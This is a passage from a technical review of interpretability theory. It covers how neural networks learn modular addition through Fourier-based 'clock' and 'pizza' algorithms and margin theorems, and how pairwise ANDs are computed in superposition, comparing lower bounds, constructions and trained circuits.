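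The logits confirm that the constant-attention network used the pizza algorithm. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of their variance, and the clock formula about 75%. The network plausibly learned the pizza because the clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied network width and attention strength, networks switched sharply between the two algorithms, and some ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel. As with multiplication, one could not have predicted the outcome from the target function alone.

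### Weights from a formula

For a simpler architecture, it is possible to write down all the weights. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, considered a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Each input number is one-hot, meaning a vector with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else, so a neuron has a separate weight for every value of a and every value of b. A neuron with frequency k and phases φ and ψ has these weights:

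- from a: cos(2πka/n + φ)
- from b: cos(2πkb/n + ψ)
- to candidate c: cos(2πkc/n + φ + ψ)

Squaring the sum of the first two produces several cosines, including cos(2πk(a + b)/n + φ + ψ). Multiplying this one by the output weight gives ½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n) plus another cosine. The phases cancel in the first term, which is the score the algorithm needs. Every other term that depends on the candidate still contains φ or ψ. With many neurons at each frequency and random phases, these unwanted terms largely cancel one another. Gromov's construction is wide because it needs this redundancy, even though the extra neurons add no new frequencies.

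Networks trained with plain gradient descent or AdamW came close to this formula. Their neurons had periodic weights, and each neuron's output phase was close to the sum of its two input phases, especially with AdamW. The match is statistical, since the formula does not specify the individual phases. The trained phases also cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases do.

The formula extends to any sum of a function of a and a function of b, such as a² + b². According to *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), networks trained to add four numbers mod 11 also learn periodic weights like those in the corresponding formula. But whether a formula exists does not reliably predict what networks can learn. Gromov found no formula for multiplication mod n, yet the same architecture learned it. Networks failed to generalise on a³ + ab² + b even when trained on more than 90% of the table.

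### Why a large margin needs every frequency

Gromov's formula shows that Fourier weights can solve modular addition, but training could have found a different solution. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* describes a network with the same activation that fits every pair of inputs, although its weights mix many frequencies. This network has a smaller margin than the Fourier solution, and the paper's main theorem explains why.

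The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, one-hot inputs, and a prime n greater than 2. It assumes at least 4(n − 1) neurons, which is 448 for n = 113, and the full table of pairs as the dataset. It measures the size of the weights by taking the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights, cubing it, adding up the cubes, and taking the cube root. Under this norm, every network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

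- Each active neuron has a single frequency, with weights and phases of the form in Gromov's formula.
- Every one of the (n − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The first property comes from the average gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. A neuron's contribution to this average is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of that frequency's components in the neuron's weights from a, from b and to the output. If a neuron splits its squared length equally between two frequencies, each term falls to (½)^1.5, or 35%, of what a single frequency would give. The two terms add up to only 71%, so the neuron contributes more by using a single frequency.

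All frequencies are equally good by this average. In the n = 7 table, the gap between the right answer and a wrong one averages 1.17 for each frequency. But the margin is the smallest gap, and it can equal the average only if every wrong answer scores the same. That requires using all the frequencies at equal strength, as in the table's last row.

The number of neurons hardly matters to the argument, because a neuron's output and its contribution to the norm both grow as the cube of its weights. Dividing the same output among more neurons therefore leaves the norm unchanged. But dropping frequencies can greatly reduce the margin. With n = 113 and a top score scaled to 1, one frequency gives a margin of 0.0015. The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer would give 0.48 at equal strength, and all 56 give 1.01.

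In experiments with n = 71, squaring networks trained with a penalty on this norm approached the theoretical maximum margin, and nearly all the power of each neuron's weights was at one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, which the theorem doesn't cover, typically about 90% of the power of a neuron's weights was at one frequency.

The smallest networks for the task look very different. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two hidden neurons are enough if the activation is a sine. One neuron computes sin(2πs/n), and the other uses a bias to compute cos(2πs/n). The output layer combines them into cos(2π(s − c)/n). This is the clock with one frequency, so its margin is tiny for large n. The construction works for any number of addends.

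In Huang and Li's experiments, sine networks reached a given accuracy at much smaller widths than ReLU networks. For a fixed amount of data, narrower networks generalised better, provided they were wide enough to train successfully. The theoretical minimum width of two was therefore a poor predictor of the width that training needed.

Huang and Li prove that a ReLU network without biases needs at least (m − n)/(n + 2) neurons to add m numbers mod n. This bound requires 83 neurons for 1,000 addends mod 10, but it is zero or negative for two addends, so it doesn't constrain networks trained on the usual task. A more informative theorem shows that no such network can be correct for two different numbers of addends unless those numbers differ by a multiple of n. When Huang and Li trained networks on between 2 and 19 addends and tested them on up to 811, the ReLU networks' accuracy fell to chance,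 while the sine networks stayed almost perfect given enough data.

### Why a handful of frequencies is often enough

The margin theorem requires all 56 frequencies for n = 113, but the transformer used five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) explains how so few can work by analogy with the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 91 = 7 × 13, the theorem lets us split a calculation mod 91 into one mod 7 and one mod 13. If the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers such as 3, 10 and 17, and only one number below 91 is in both.

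A cosine neuron can respond to a coset. With n = 66 and frequency 11, its weights repeat every 6 numbers, so it responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. There are no such cosets when n = 67, which is prime, but a neuron with frequency 11 behaves almost the same way. Adding 6 to the input moves its angle by 66/67 of a turn, so it responds strongly at 0, slightly less at 6 and 61, less again at 12 and 55, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In the algorithm they propose, the neurons at each frequency raise the logits of an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the total is highest for the number whose logit every frequency raises.

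The paper argues that clocks and pizzas are both versions of this algorithm. The two do agree at this level of description, but the description is loose because, by the paper's own proof, every sinusoidal neuron responds to approximate cosets. The evidence therefore depends on whether neurons are sinusoidal and how many frequencies networks use.

McCracken and colleagues found good support for the first claim. When they replaced first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves in networks with one to four layers, accuracy usually stayed at 100% across a wide grid of learning rates and weight decays. For deeper transformer layers, the fits also needed terms in cos(w(a + b)), where the two inputs are already combined.

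For the number of frequencies, they model the logit of each candidate as a sum of m cosines whose frequencies are chosen at random. The right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores at least δm less, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, a success probability ρ of 0.9 and a margin parameter δ of 0.1, the numerator is 9.45 + 3.22 = 12.67 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. So m has to exceed 5.18, which means six of the 56 frequencies are enough. For n = 1,000,000, the same formula gives 13 out of half a million. These numbers are estimates rather than guarantees, because the derivation approximates both the cosine and a factorial.

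A logarithmic number of frequencies is also necessary to keep the relative margin constant. By a theorem of Dirichlet, for any choice of m frequencies there is a wrong answer that differs from the right one by at most about n^(−1/m) of a turn at every frequency. If m grows more slowly than log n, this difference shrinks to zero as n grows, and the wrong answer's score approaches the right answer's.

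The measured counts follow the prediction. McCracken and colleagues trained feed-forward networks with learned embeddings for values of n up to 4,999, and both kinds of transformer for values up to 4,013. These included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. In each case, a logarithmic curve fitted the number of learned frequencies very closely. Changing the width or the batch size shifted the counts, but they still grew logarithmically with n. Solutions with a single frequency were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings, as expected from their poor margins.

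The number of frequencies a network learns, however, depends heavily on its architecture. For n from 59 to 66, networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned about n/2 frequencies, as expected from the margin theorem. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

One possible reason is the way weight decay acts on networks with different numbers of layers. Suppose that each frequency has its own part of the network. In a ReLU network with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, a part's output is the product of two layers of weights, so it is proportional to that part's share of the squared norm. Spreading the norm over many frequencies then costs nothing. An embedding or an extra layer adds a third factor, and the output becomes proportional to the share raised to the power 1.5. With the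 same total norm, K equal parts now produce only 1/√K of the output that a single part would. For n = 113 this changes which network has the largest margin:

| Frequencies | Relative margin, two layers of weights | Relative margin, three layers of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 5 (14, 35, 41, 42, 52) | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| All 56 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

With three layers of weights, the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found would give a larger margin than the full set. This rough argument treats the parts as equal and separate and ignores the biases of optimisers such as Adam. If it is right, margin maximisation predicts both the full set of frequencies in the shallowest networks and the handful in deeper ones.

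### How initial weights select the frequencies

None of these arguments determines which frequencies a given network will use. McCracken and colleagues trained 100,000 networks with n = 91 and another 100,000 with n = 89, and each frequency appeared about equally often. Frequencies that divide n exactly were more common in networks trained with n = 66, as the researchers had first expected, but not in those trained with n = 91, even though 91 is divisible by 7 and 13.

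The random starting weights seem to determine which frequency each neuron learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed training in a network with one hidden layer in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency with the best combination of large initial magnitude and well-aligned phases outgrows the rest.

The reason is positive feedback. At each frequency, a neuron has three components, one each in its weights from a, its weights from b and its weights to the output. Early in training, each component grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three have size x and their phases are aligned, x grows at a rate proportional to x². If the components at one frequency start at 0.10 and those at another start at 0.09, the first set will reach 10 when the second has reached only 0.83,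 so an 11% lead becomes a twelvefold one.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, reached similar equations without assuming that Fourier components matter. They calculated the main terms of the gradient from statistics of the training data, such as how often each answer occurs with each input. For modular addition, these statistics form matrices that shift every number by a fixed amount, and the Fourier waves are the patterns that such shifts only rescale. The frequencies therefore grow almost independently of one another while the weights are small. This analysis comes closer to a real forecast than the margin theorem does, because it starts from the data and the training method. Wang and colleagues also applied it to XOR and observed the frequency it predicted.

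Weight decay adds a threshold, because it shrinks a component of size x in proportion to x, while feedback increases it in proportion to x². A neuron whose components all start below the threshold shrinks towards zero. In experiments that included some deliberately wrong labels, networks without weight decay memorised all the training examples and got none of the test pairs right. A small amount of weight decay led to almost perfect test accuracy, and too much prevented the network from learning.

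This account offers another explanation for why wide networks cover every frequency. In the main experiment of He and colleagues, with n = 23, the 512 neurons together used all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that frequencies are spread almost evenly over the neurons in a generalised version of the task. If each of 512 neurons were assigned one of 11 frequencies independently and at random, the chance of missing any frequency would be negligible. Full coverage is therefore weak evidence that training has reached the maximum margin. The narrower prediction that each neuron has one frequency and matching phases is a better test.

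### A neuron that never settles on one frequency

Even that prediction has exceptions. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, disproved the conjecture that a single ReLU neuron that is active on at least one pair at the start of training almost surely ends up with one frequency. The neuron is trained on the full table of pairs for a prime n of at least 5, with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay.

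In the counterexample, the neuron is active only on the pair (0, 0), and its output weights favour every wrong answer over the right one. Training lowers the loss by reducing the neuron's response to that pair. After a finite time the response reaches 0, the neuron becomes inactive on every pair, and its weights never change again. The final weights are flat except for a spike at the number 0. A spike contains all frequencies equally, so each has a share of 2/(n − 1), which is 1.8% for n = 113.

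The argument works for a whole region of starting weights, so random initialisation has a positive probability of landing there, but that probability is tiny for larger n. If the neuron is inactive on all pairs of nonzero numbers, either its n − 1 weights for nonzero values of a or its n − 1 weights for nonzero values of b must all be negative. With symmetric random weights and n = 113, this happens less than once in 10³³ starts. An appendix drafted by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol describes other failures, including a neuron that stays active forever and memorises one pair. It also extends the result to full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size and to smooth activations that are exactly 0 for negative inputs.

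The counterexample disproves the claim that training forces every initially active ReLU neuron into a single frequency. It does not cover Adam, momentum, random minibatches, or activations that are positive everywhere, such as softplus. It also doesn't contradict the margin theorem, which requires at least 4(n − 1) neurons, because a single neuron can't solve the task. Lyu and Li's result about margins doesn't apply because Memana's neuron never brings the loss close to 0. The counterexample also doesn't show that wide networks fail to form Fourier circuits, since they can solve the task even if a few of their neurons die.

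### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Much of this theory explained a result that was already known. Gromov's paper cites an earlier blog post on the transformer's algorithm, and the margin theorem appeared ten months after Nanda and colleagues' paper. The logarithmic count is closer to a prediction, because McCracken and colleagues tested it on many values of n, while earlier work had mostly used a few primes.

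Defining "optimal" as having the largest margin best matches what networks learn. This criterion accounts for the algorithm and, in the simplest architecture, for the form of each neuron's weights. Minimizing the number of neurons would have predicted the three-neuron ReLU network or the two-neuron sine network, and neither resembles what training produced. The largest-margin criterion does not predict which frequencies a network will use, which requires knowing its initial weights, and it has not yet explained why a network learns the clock algorithm or the pizza algorithm.

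## The AND of every pair of inputs: bounds, a sparse construction and a dense learned circuit

Parity and modular addition each have a single answer that depends on every input. A layer of a large network more plausibly computes many functions at once, each depending on only a few inputs. Theorists study this situation with a simple function, AND. Given m inputs, each 0 or 1, the network must output the ANDs of many pairs. A single ReLU neuron can compute one AND, so giving every pair its own neuron takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, which is 4,950 for 100 inputs and 499,500 for 1,000.

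Far fewer neurons can be enough if the inputs are sparse, meaning that at most s of them are 1 at any time. Many ANDs can then share a neuron, because they rarely use it at once. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than there are neurons. The number of ANDs that a given number of neurons can compute depends on whether the network has to compute one fixed set or any set someone might choose.

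### Counting the possible tasks

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for this kind of computation. Their task comes with an ordered list of m′ pairs of inputs, and output number i must be the AND of pair number i. A single architecture has to be able to serve every possible list, and only its weights change from one list to the next. For m = m′ = 1,000, the argument has three steps:

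1. There are 499,500 pairs to choose from, so there are 499,500 × 499,499 × … × 498,501 ordered lists of 1,000 different pairs, or about 2^18,929.
2. Any two lists differ in some position. If only the two inputs that the first list pairs in that position are on, the output there must be 1 for the first list and 0 for the second. The same weights therefore cannot serve both lists.
3. Weights that take B bits to write down have at most 2^B settings. Serving every list therefore takes about 18,900 bits.

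At 8 bits per weight, that is about 2,400 weights, as many as in one matrix connecting 49 neurons to another 49. About 8,500 of the bits specify only the order of the outputs. A network that could output the same ANDs in any order would still need about 10,400 bits.

The bound still holds if the network makes some mistakes, but proving this requires choosing the test inputs carefully. Of the 499,500 inputs with exactly two ones, only 1,000 turn on any output, so a network that always outputs 0 would be right on 99.8% of them. Adler and Shavit therefore test the network only on those 1,000 inputs and consider orderings of the list that differ on many of them. If the network is allowed to be wrong on 10% of these inputs, their formula still requires about 6,600 bits.

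In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits, so a network with a fixed number of square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit also give a construction with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons, which routes the two inputs of many of the ANDs into shared channels. It makes no errors, and its inputs and outputs can both be in superposition. For a million ANDs, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. The construction assumes that at most two inputs are on. Allowing up to s of them multiplies the number of neurons by a factor on the order of s · 2^s · log m, and s · 2^s is 10,240 for s = 10.

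The lower bound applies to the ability to handle every list, not to any particular list. Almost every list needs that many bits, but a regular one, such as (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), ..., may need far fewer. Adler and Shavit also interpret their bound as a limit on how far engineers can compress a model without losing accuracy. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this would require showing that the model has to retain the ability to handle arbitrary lists.

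### Why storing features is cheaper

By the same bound, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, because each feature needs only its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with n. Storing m′ sparse features can therefore take as few as on the order of log m′ neurons. Doubling the number of neurons roughly squares the number of features a layer can store but less than quadruples the number it can compute.

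The difference arises because 19 bits are enough to identify which two of 1,000 inputs are on, but to compute 1,000 arbitrary ANDs, the weights have to record which pair each output uses. That takes about 19 bits per output. Before this result, nothing ruled out computing exponentially many features in superposition.

### A sparse construction for all pairs

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task called the universal AND, which covers every pair of inputs rather than a list of chosen pairs. One layer of d ReLU neurons receives m inputs, at most s of which are on. For each pair, some linear readout (a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs) must come within ε of the pair's AND.

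Their construction chooses the first-layer weights at random. Each weight is 1 with probability

p = log² m / √d

and 0 otherwise, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs the number of active inputs that it reads, minus 1, or 0 if it reads none. To read the AND of inputs i and j, the readout averages all the neurons that read both.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and p is 0.1. About 100 neurons then read both i and j. Their average behaves as follows:

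- If only i and j are on, all 100 neurons output 1, and the average is 1.
- If a third input is also on, about 10 of the 100 read it too and output 2, so the average is 1.1.
- If i and the third input are on but j is off, those 10 neurons output 1, and the average is 0.1.
- If i and j are off but two other inputs are on, only about one of the 100 neurons reads both, and the average is 0.01.

These 10,000 neurons compute the AND of 499,500 pairs, with small errors. A smaller p would reduce the interference from other inputs, but it would also leave fewer neurons to average over, because only about dp² neurons receive both inputs of any given pair. With the formula for p above, dp² is log⁴ m, and the share of those neurons that a third input disturbs shrinks like log² m/√d.

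For a fixed s, Hänni and colleagues conclude that on the order of log⁸ m/ε² neurons are enough. This grows more slowly than any power of m, but it is large at practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs, which is a twentieth of the number of pairs but still 25,000 neurons per input. With 100 inputs, log⁸ m is about 200,000 even with natural logarithms, whereas one neuron per pair would take only 4,950, so the theorem gives no useful estimate for a small network.

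If the inputs are in superposition, the width becomes roughly √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors. There are about m²/2 outputs, so for a fixed ε the width is about the fourth root of the number of outputs, well below the square root in Adler and Shavit's lower bound. The two results don't conflict because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the universal AND is one fixed function, while the lower bound applies to an architecture whose weights can select any list. The two papers also count the readout's resources differently.

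### Random weights already contain the answers

The same paper gives a second solution, in which the first layer has random Gaussian weights and zero biases, much like a network before training. Hänni and colleagues prove that if this layer is wide enough, then with high probability a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from it with error on the order of 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

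The readout sorts the neurons by the signs of their weights on the two inputs. It adds the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights are standard normal and no other input is on, the averages are:

| Inputs that are on | Same signs | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
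| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When both inputs are on, their weights reinforce each other in neurons where they have the same sign and partly cancel in neurons where they have opposite signs. The inputs to the ReLU are therefore more spread out in the first group, which gives that group a higher average output. Multiplying the difference between the two groups' averages by about 2.1 gives the AND. Other active inputs add noise to every neuron, but when the AND is 0 they affect both groups equally on average.

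Hänni and colleagues take this as evidence that real networks may well compute in this way. The same result also weakens evidence from probes, the linear readouts that researchers often train to test whether a network represents some property. If random weights already make every AND readable, a successful probe for an AND doesn't show that training created that feature or that later layers use it.

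A trained network with the first solution would have mostly zero weights and a readout that only adds neurons, while one with the second would have dense weights and a readout that adds some neurons and subtracts others.

### A dense circuit in a trained network

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the universal AND to see which circuit they would learn. The main network had m = 100 inputs and d = 1,000 ReLU neurons, and exactly s = 3 inputs were on in each example. A linear readout produced the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs.

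With three inputs on, only 3 of the 4,950 pairs have both inputs on, while 291 have one on and 4,656 have neither, so a network that always output 0 would have a very low average error. To prevent this, Newgas weighted the squared errors so that each of these cases contributed equally to the loss. Training included weight decay and continued for 6,000 epochs. The choice of loss can matter a great deal. On a related task, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network that learned a sparse code when trained on the fourth power of the errors.

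Newgas's network solved the task with a simple pattern in which each neuron's first-layer weights took only two values, about 0.1 and −0.25 in a representative case. Each weight had the positive value with probability 0.75, and which inputs received which value seemed random. None of the weights was close to zero, so every neuron responded to every input.

For any pair of inputs, this pattern divides the neurons into four classes:

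| Class | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% |

If all the other inputs are off and the bias is 0.05, the classes have these outputs:

| Class | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
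| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly the AND, and the trained readout weights closely matched this combination. A different pair of inputs divides the same neurons into four different classes, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. In the sparse construction, a neuron contributes only to the outputs for pairs of inputs that it reads.

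The first layer isn't specialised for AND, because other readouts from the same neurons give other functions. For example, (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on.

The pattern persisted over a wide range of widths, with more noise in narrower networks. Even networks with enough neurons to assign a separate one to each pair did not do so. When 10 or more of the 100 inputs were on, the networks tended to learn worse solutions, especially if they had no more neurons than inputs. Some output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, and others left the first layer at its starting values and relied entirely on the readout.

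### Which theory the learned circuit matches

The trained weights resemble the sparse construction in that each weight is one of two values, chosen at random. But the trained network's algorithm is much closer to the solution with random Gaussian weights. Neurons in classes A and C have two weights of the same sign, and those in B1 and B2 have two weights of opposite signs. The trained readout adds the outputs of the first group and subtracts those of the second, exactly as in the proof by Hänni and colleagues.

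Newgas tested this similarity by freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout, whose weights formed a similar pattern. In an earlier post on the experiment, *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, Newgas reported that freezing the first layer made the loss worse only by a constant factor. The theory of random networks thus predicted the algorithm, but this prediction was easy to satisfy, because the network could do most of the task with an untrained first layer. The theory did not predict that the weights would settle on two values. Newgas expects this two-value pattern only in toy models, and it became less clear when the number of active inputs varied between examples.

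### Testing the explanation for density

Why did training produce the dense circuit instead of the sparse construction? Newgas argues that the dense circuit has less noise. The argument treats the other active inputs as a random contribution to each neuron. If a neuron's weights take the value u with probability p and l otherwise, the variance of that contribution is about

(u − l)² · s · p(1 − p).

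The ReLU then multiplies the variance by some constant β. In the sparse construction, u is 1 and l is 0, and the readout averages about dp² neurons. The variance of its output is therefore

β · s · (1 − p) / (dp).

With p = log² m/√d, this is on the order of s/(√d · log² m). In the dense circuit, all d neurons contribute. But the interference also blurs the differences between the four classes, so the readout needs weights about √s times larger. Newgas's formula for the variance simplifies to

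16β · (u − l)² · s² / (d · p(1 − p)),

which is on the order of s²/d when p is constant. The dense circuit has the lower variance if s grows more slowly than √d/log² m.

Newgas acknowledges that the derivation makes several approximations. It replaces the effect of the ReLU with a constant factor, treats the interference as independent of the two inputs of interest, and drops constant factors from the final comparison. It also compares only random noise, although the sparse construction's readout also has a systematic error because interference can only raise its output. Newgas does not explain why the weights took the values they did.

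The condition also fails in the experiment it is meant to explain. With m = 100 and d = 1,000, √d/log² m is about 1.5, but s was 3. Keeping the constant factors makes the mismatch larger. For the representative weights, the formulas give variances of 0.094β for the dense circuit and 0.0015β for the construction, so by this measure the construction should have been about 60 times better.

The reason is that the construction isn't sparse at this size. Its connection probability is

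p = log² 100 / √1,000 = 21.2 / 31.6 ≈ 0.67,

so each neuron would read two-thirds of the inputs. (With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 1.4, which is not a probability at all.) Reducing p to 0.1 would take about 45,000 neurons, nine times the number of pairs. To have both a connection probability of 0.1 and fewer neurons than pairs, an experiment would need at least about 570 inputs and 162,000 neurons. Newgas's experiment therefore doesn't test the regime for which the construction was designed.

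A direct calculation does favour the dense circuit, but for a different reason. The table below gives the mean and standard deviation of the output for three active inputs and 1,000 neurons. The calculation uses the representative weights and the class averages of the readout for the dense circuit, and the original readout for the sparse construction. The values were calculated, not measured from the trained network.

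| Inputs of the pair that are on | Target | Dense circuit | Construction, p = 0.67 | Construction, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.05 ± 0.03 | 1.67 ± 0.02 | 1.10 ± 0.09 |
| One | 0 | 0 ± 0.06 | 1.34 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.13 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.06 |
| Root-mean-square error, cases weighted equally | | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.16 |

At p = 0.67 the construction has very little noise, but its outputs are far from the targets. At p = 0.1, close to the best value for this readout, its error is still about twice that of the dense circuit.

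The dense circuit does better because its readout subtracts. If only the first input of a pair is on, classes A and B1 have the same average output, and so do B2 and C. The interference from other inputs therefore cancels on average, whatever its size. The construction's readout only adds, so interference always raises the output. Subtraction would make even 0-or-1 weights work at p = 0.67. The combination A + C − B1 − B2 would then average 0.33 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so multiplying it by 3 would give the AND. At this size, the form of the readout seems to matter more than the number of zeros in the first layer.

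Weight decay probably favoured the dense circuit too, as Newgas suggests. With the representative weights, the circuit's total squared norm is about 4,600. A circuit with a separate neuron for each of the 4,950 pairs would have a total squared norm of about 17,000, even with each neuron's weights balanced to minimise it. This difference may explain why networks with more than enough neurons for the second circuit did not learn it, even though it has no error. Here again, a small weight norm predicts the learned circuit better than a simple wiring diagram does.

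Adler and Shavit's lower bound on neurons does not apply to this result because it assumes square weight matrices, whereas this network's readout has about five million weights for the 4,950 outputs. The network also had to compute only one fixed function, and its inputs arrived one per coordinate instead of in superposition. Adler and Shavit note that an earlier construction with such inputs and outputs uses fewer neurons than their bound. Newgas reserves the term "computation in superposition" for networks whose inputs are already in superposition, and so calls this task "compressed computation".

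### How the required width depends on the definition of success

When the inputs are in superposition, even a fully specified method has no single optimal width. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) calculates exact first-order widths for reading every pairwise AND from a random code. The width d is the length of the stored vector, not the number of neurons that read it, because every AND has its own threshold gate.

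In this model, a random k of the m features are on. Each feature has a random Gaussian direction, and the stored vector is the sum of the active features' directions. The dot product of this vector with a feature's direction is about 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off, plus noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). The gate for a pair adds the two features' dot products, which gives about 0, 1 or 2, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a cut-off such as 3/2.

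Li and colleagues consider two definitions of success. One requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach 0. The other requires the probability that every output is right to approach 1. They also compare a cut-off of 3/2 with the best possible cut-off. The widths below are in units of k log m, with natural logarithms:

| Requirement | Cut-off 3/2, log m far above log k | Best cut-off, log m far above log k | Cut-off 3/2, m = k⁴ | Best cut-off, m = k⁴ |
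|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors approaches 0 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Probability of no errors approaches 1 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12.5 |

The figures for very large m follow from the pairs with exactly one input on, which cause the most errors. There are about km of them, and with a cut-off of 3/2, each gives a wrong output if its noise exceeds ½. The noise in a sum of two readings has a standard deviation of √(2k/d). If these noises were independent, the largest would be about √(4k log m/d), and keeping it below ½ would require d to exceed 16k log m. Calculating d from the expected number of errors gives the same bound, because dependence between errors doesn't change their expected number.

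In fact, the pairs share the same m readings. The largest noise among the inactive features is only about √(2k log m/d), and the active features are too few to add much. Keeping this noise below ½ requires a width of only 8k log m. Raising the cut-off from 3/2 to almost 2 doubles the noise that the gate can tolerate in these pairs, which divides the required width by four in both cases.

The definitions of success can give very different results. One unusually large reading makes many outputs wrong at once, so rare inputs can dominate the expected number of errors. In one simulation with k = 1,024 and m = k⁶⁴, at 1.5 times the width needed for reliability, every output was right in all 4,096 random draws, yet the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

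The cut-off also matters at less extreme sizes. With k = 1,024, m = k⁴ and a width 35% above the optimised requirement, a cut-off tuned for reliability gave entirely correct outputs on 3,984 of 4,096 draws, compared with 2 draws for a cut-off of 3/2.

Changing the other requirements affects the width even more. If the same code has to work for every possible set of k active features, the width grows like k² log m. If the code doesn't have to be a sum of directions, 2k dimensions are enough for all the ANDs, but the code needs very large coefficients and leaves tiny margins, much like the single-frequency solutions to modular addition. Newgas's training loss was a weighted average of squared errors over the outputs. As Li and colleagues point out, an average over outputs can be tiny even if most inputs produce at least one mistake, so training on such a loss doesn't force a network to have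 the width that either definition of success requires.

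## Boolean formulas and name pairs: a predicted code that training partly finds

Adler and Shavit published a construction for computing many ANDs in 2024, without knowing whether gradient descent ever produces anything like it. The construction relies on a mechanism specific enough to look for in a trained network. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) searched for that mechanism in small networks trained on Boolean formulas.

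### One set of neurons for each AND

The construction assigns each AND a set of neurons, called its code. Both inputs, x and y, connect to every neuron in the code with weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If no other inputs are on, each neuron in the code therefore computes ReLU(x + y − 1), which equals x AND y. The next layer averages over the code. Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction instead assigns a set of neurons to each input.

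Different ANDs can share neurons if their codes overlap only a little. Suppose that (x3 AND x6) uses neurons 4 and 10, (x2 AND x4) uses neurons 2 and 8, and (x7 AND x9) uses neurons 2 and 11:

| Inputs that are on | Neurons that output 1 | Average for x3 AND x6 | Average for x2 AND x4 | Average for x7 AND x9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x6 | 4, 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x4 | 2, 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2, x7 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
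| x2, x3 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.75 gives the right answer in every row. Larger codes leave a wider margin for error, because two codes of six neurons that share one neuron would produce a false reading of only 1/6. The general construction assigns neurons to codes at random, with on the order of log m neurons per code for m inputs.

An input that appears in many ANDs would need a place in many codes, so its activity would spread over much of the layer. Adler and Shavit therefore use these codes only for inputs that appear in at most m′^(1/4) of the m′ ANDs, and handle the other inputs differently.

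### What a network trained on eight ANDs learned

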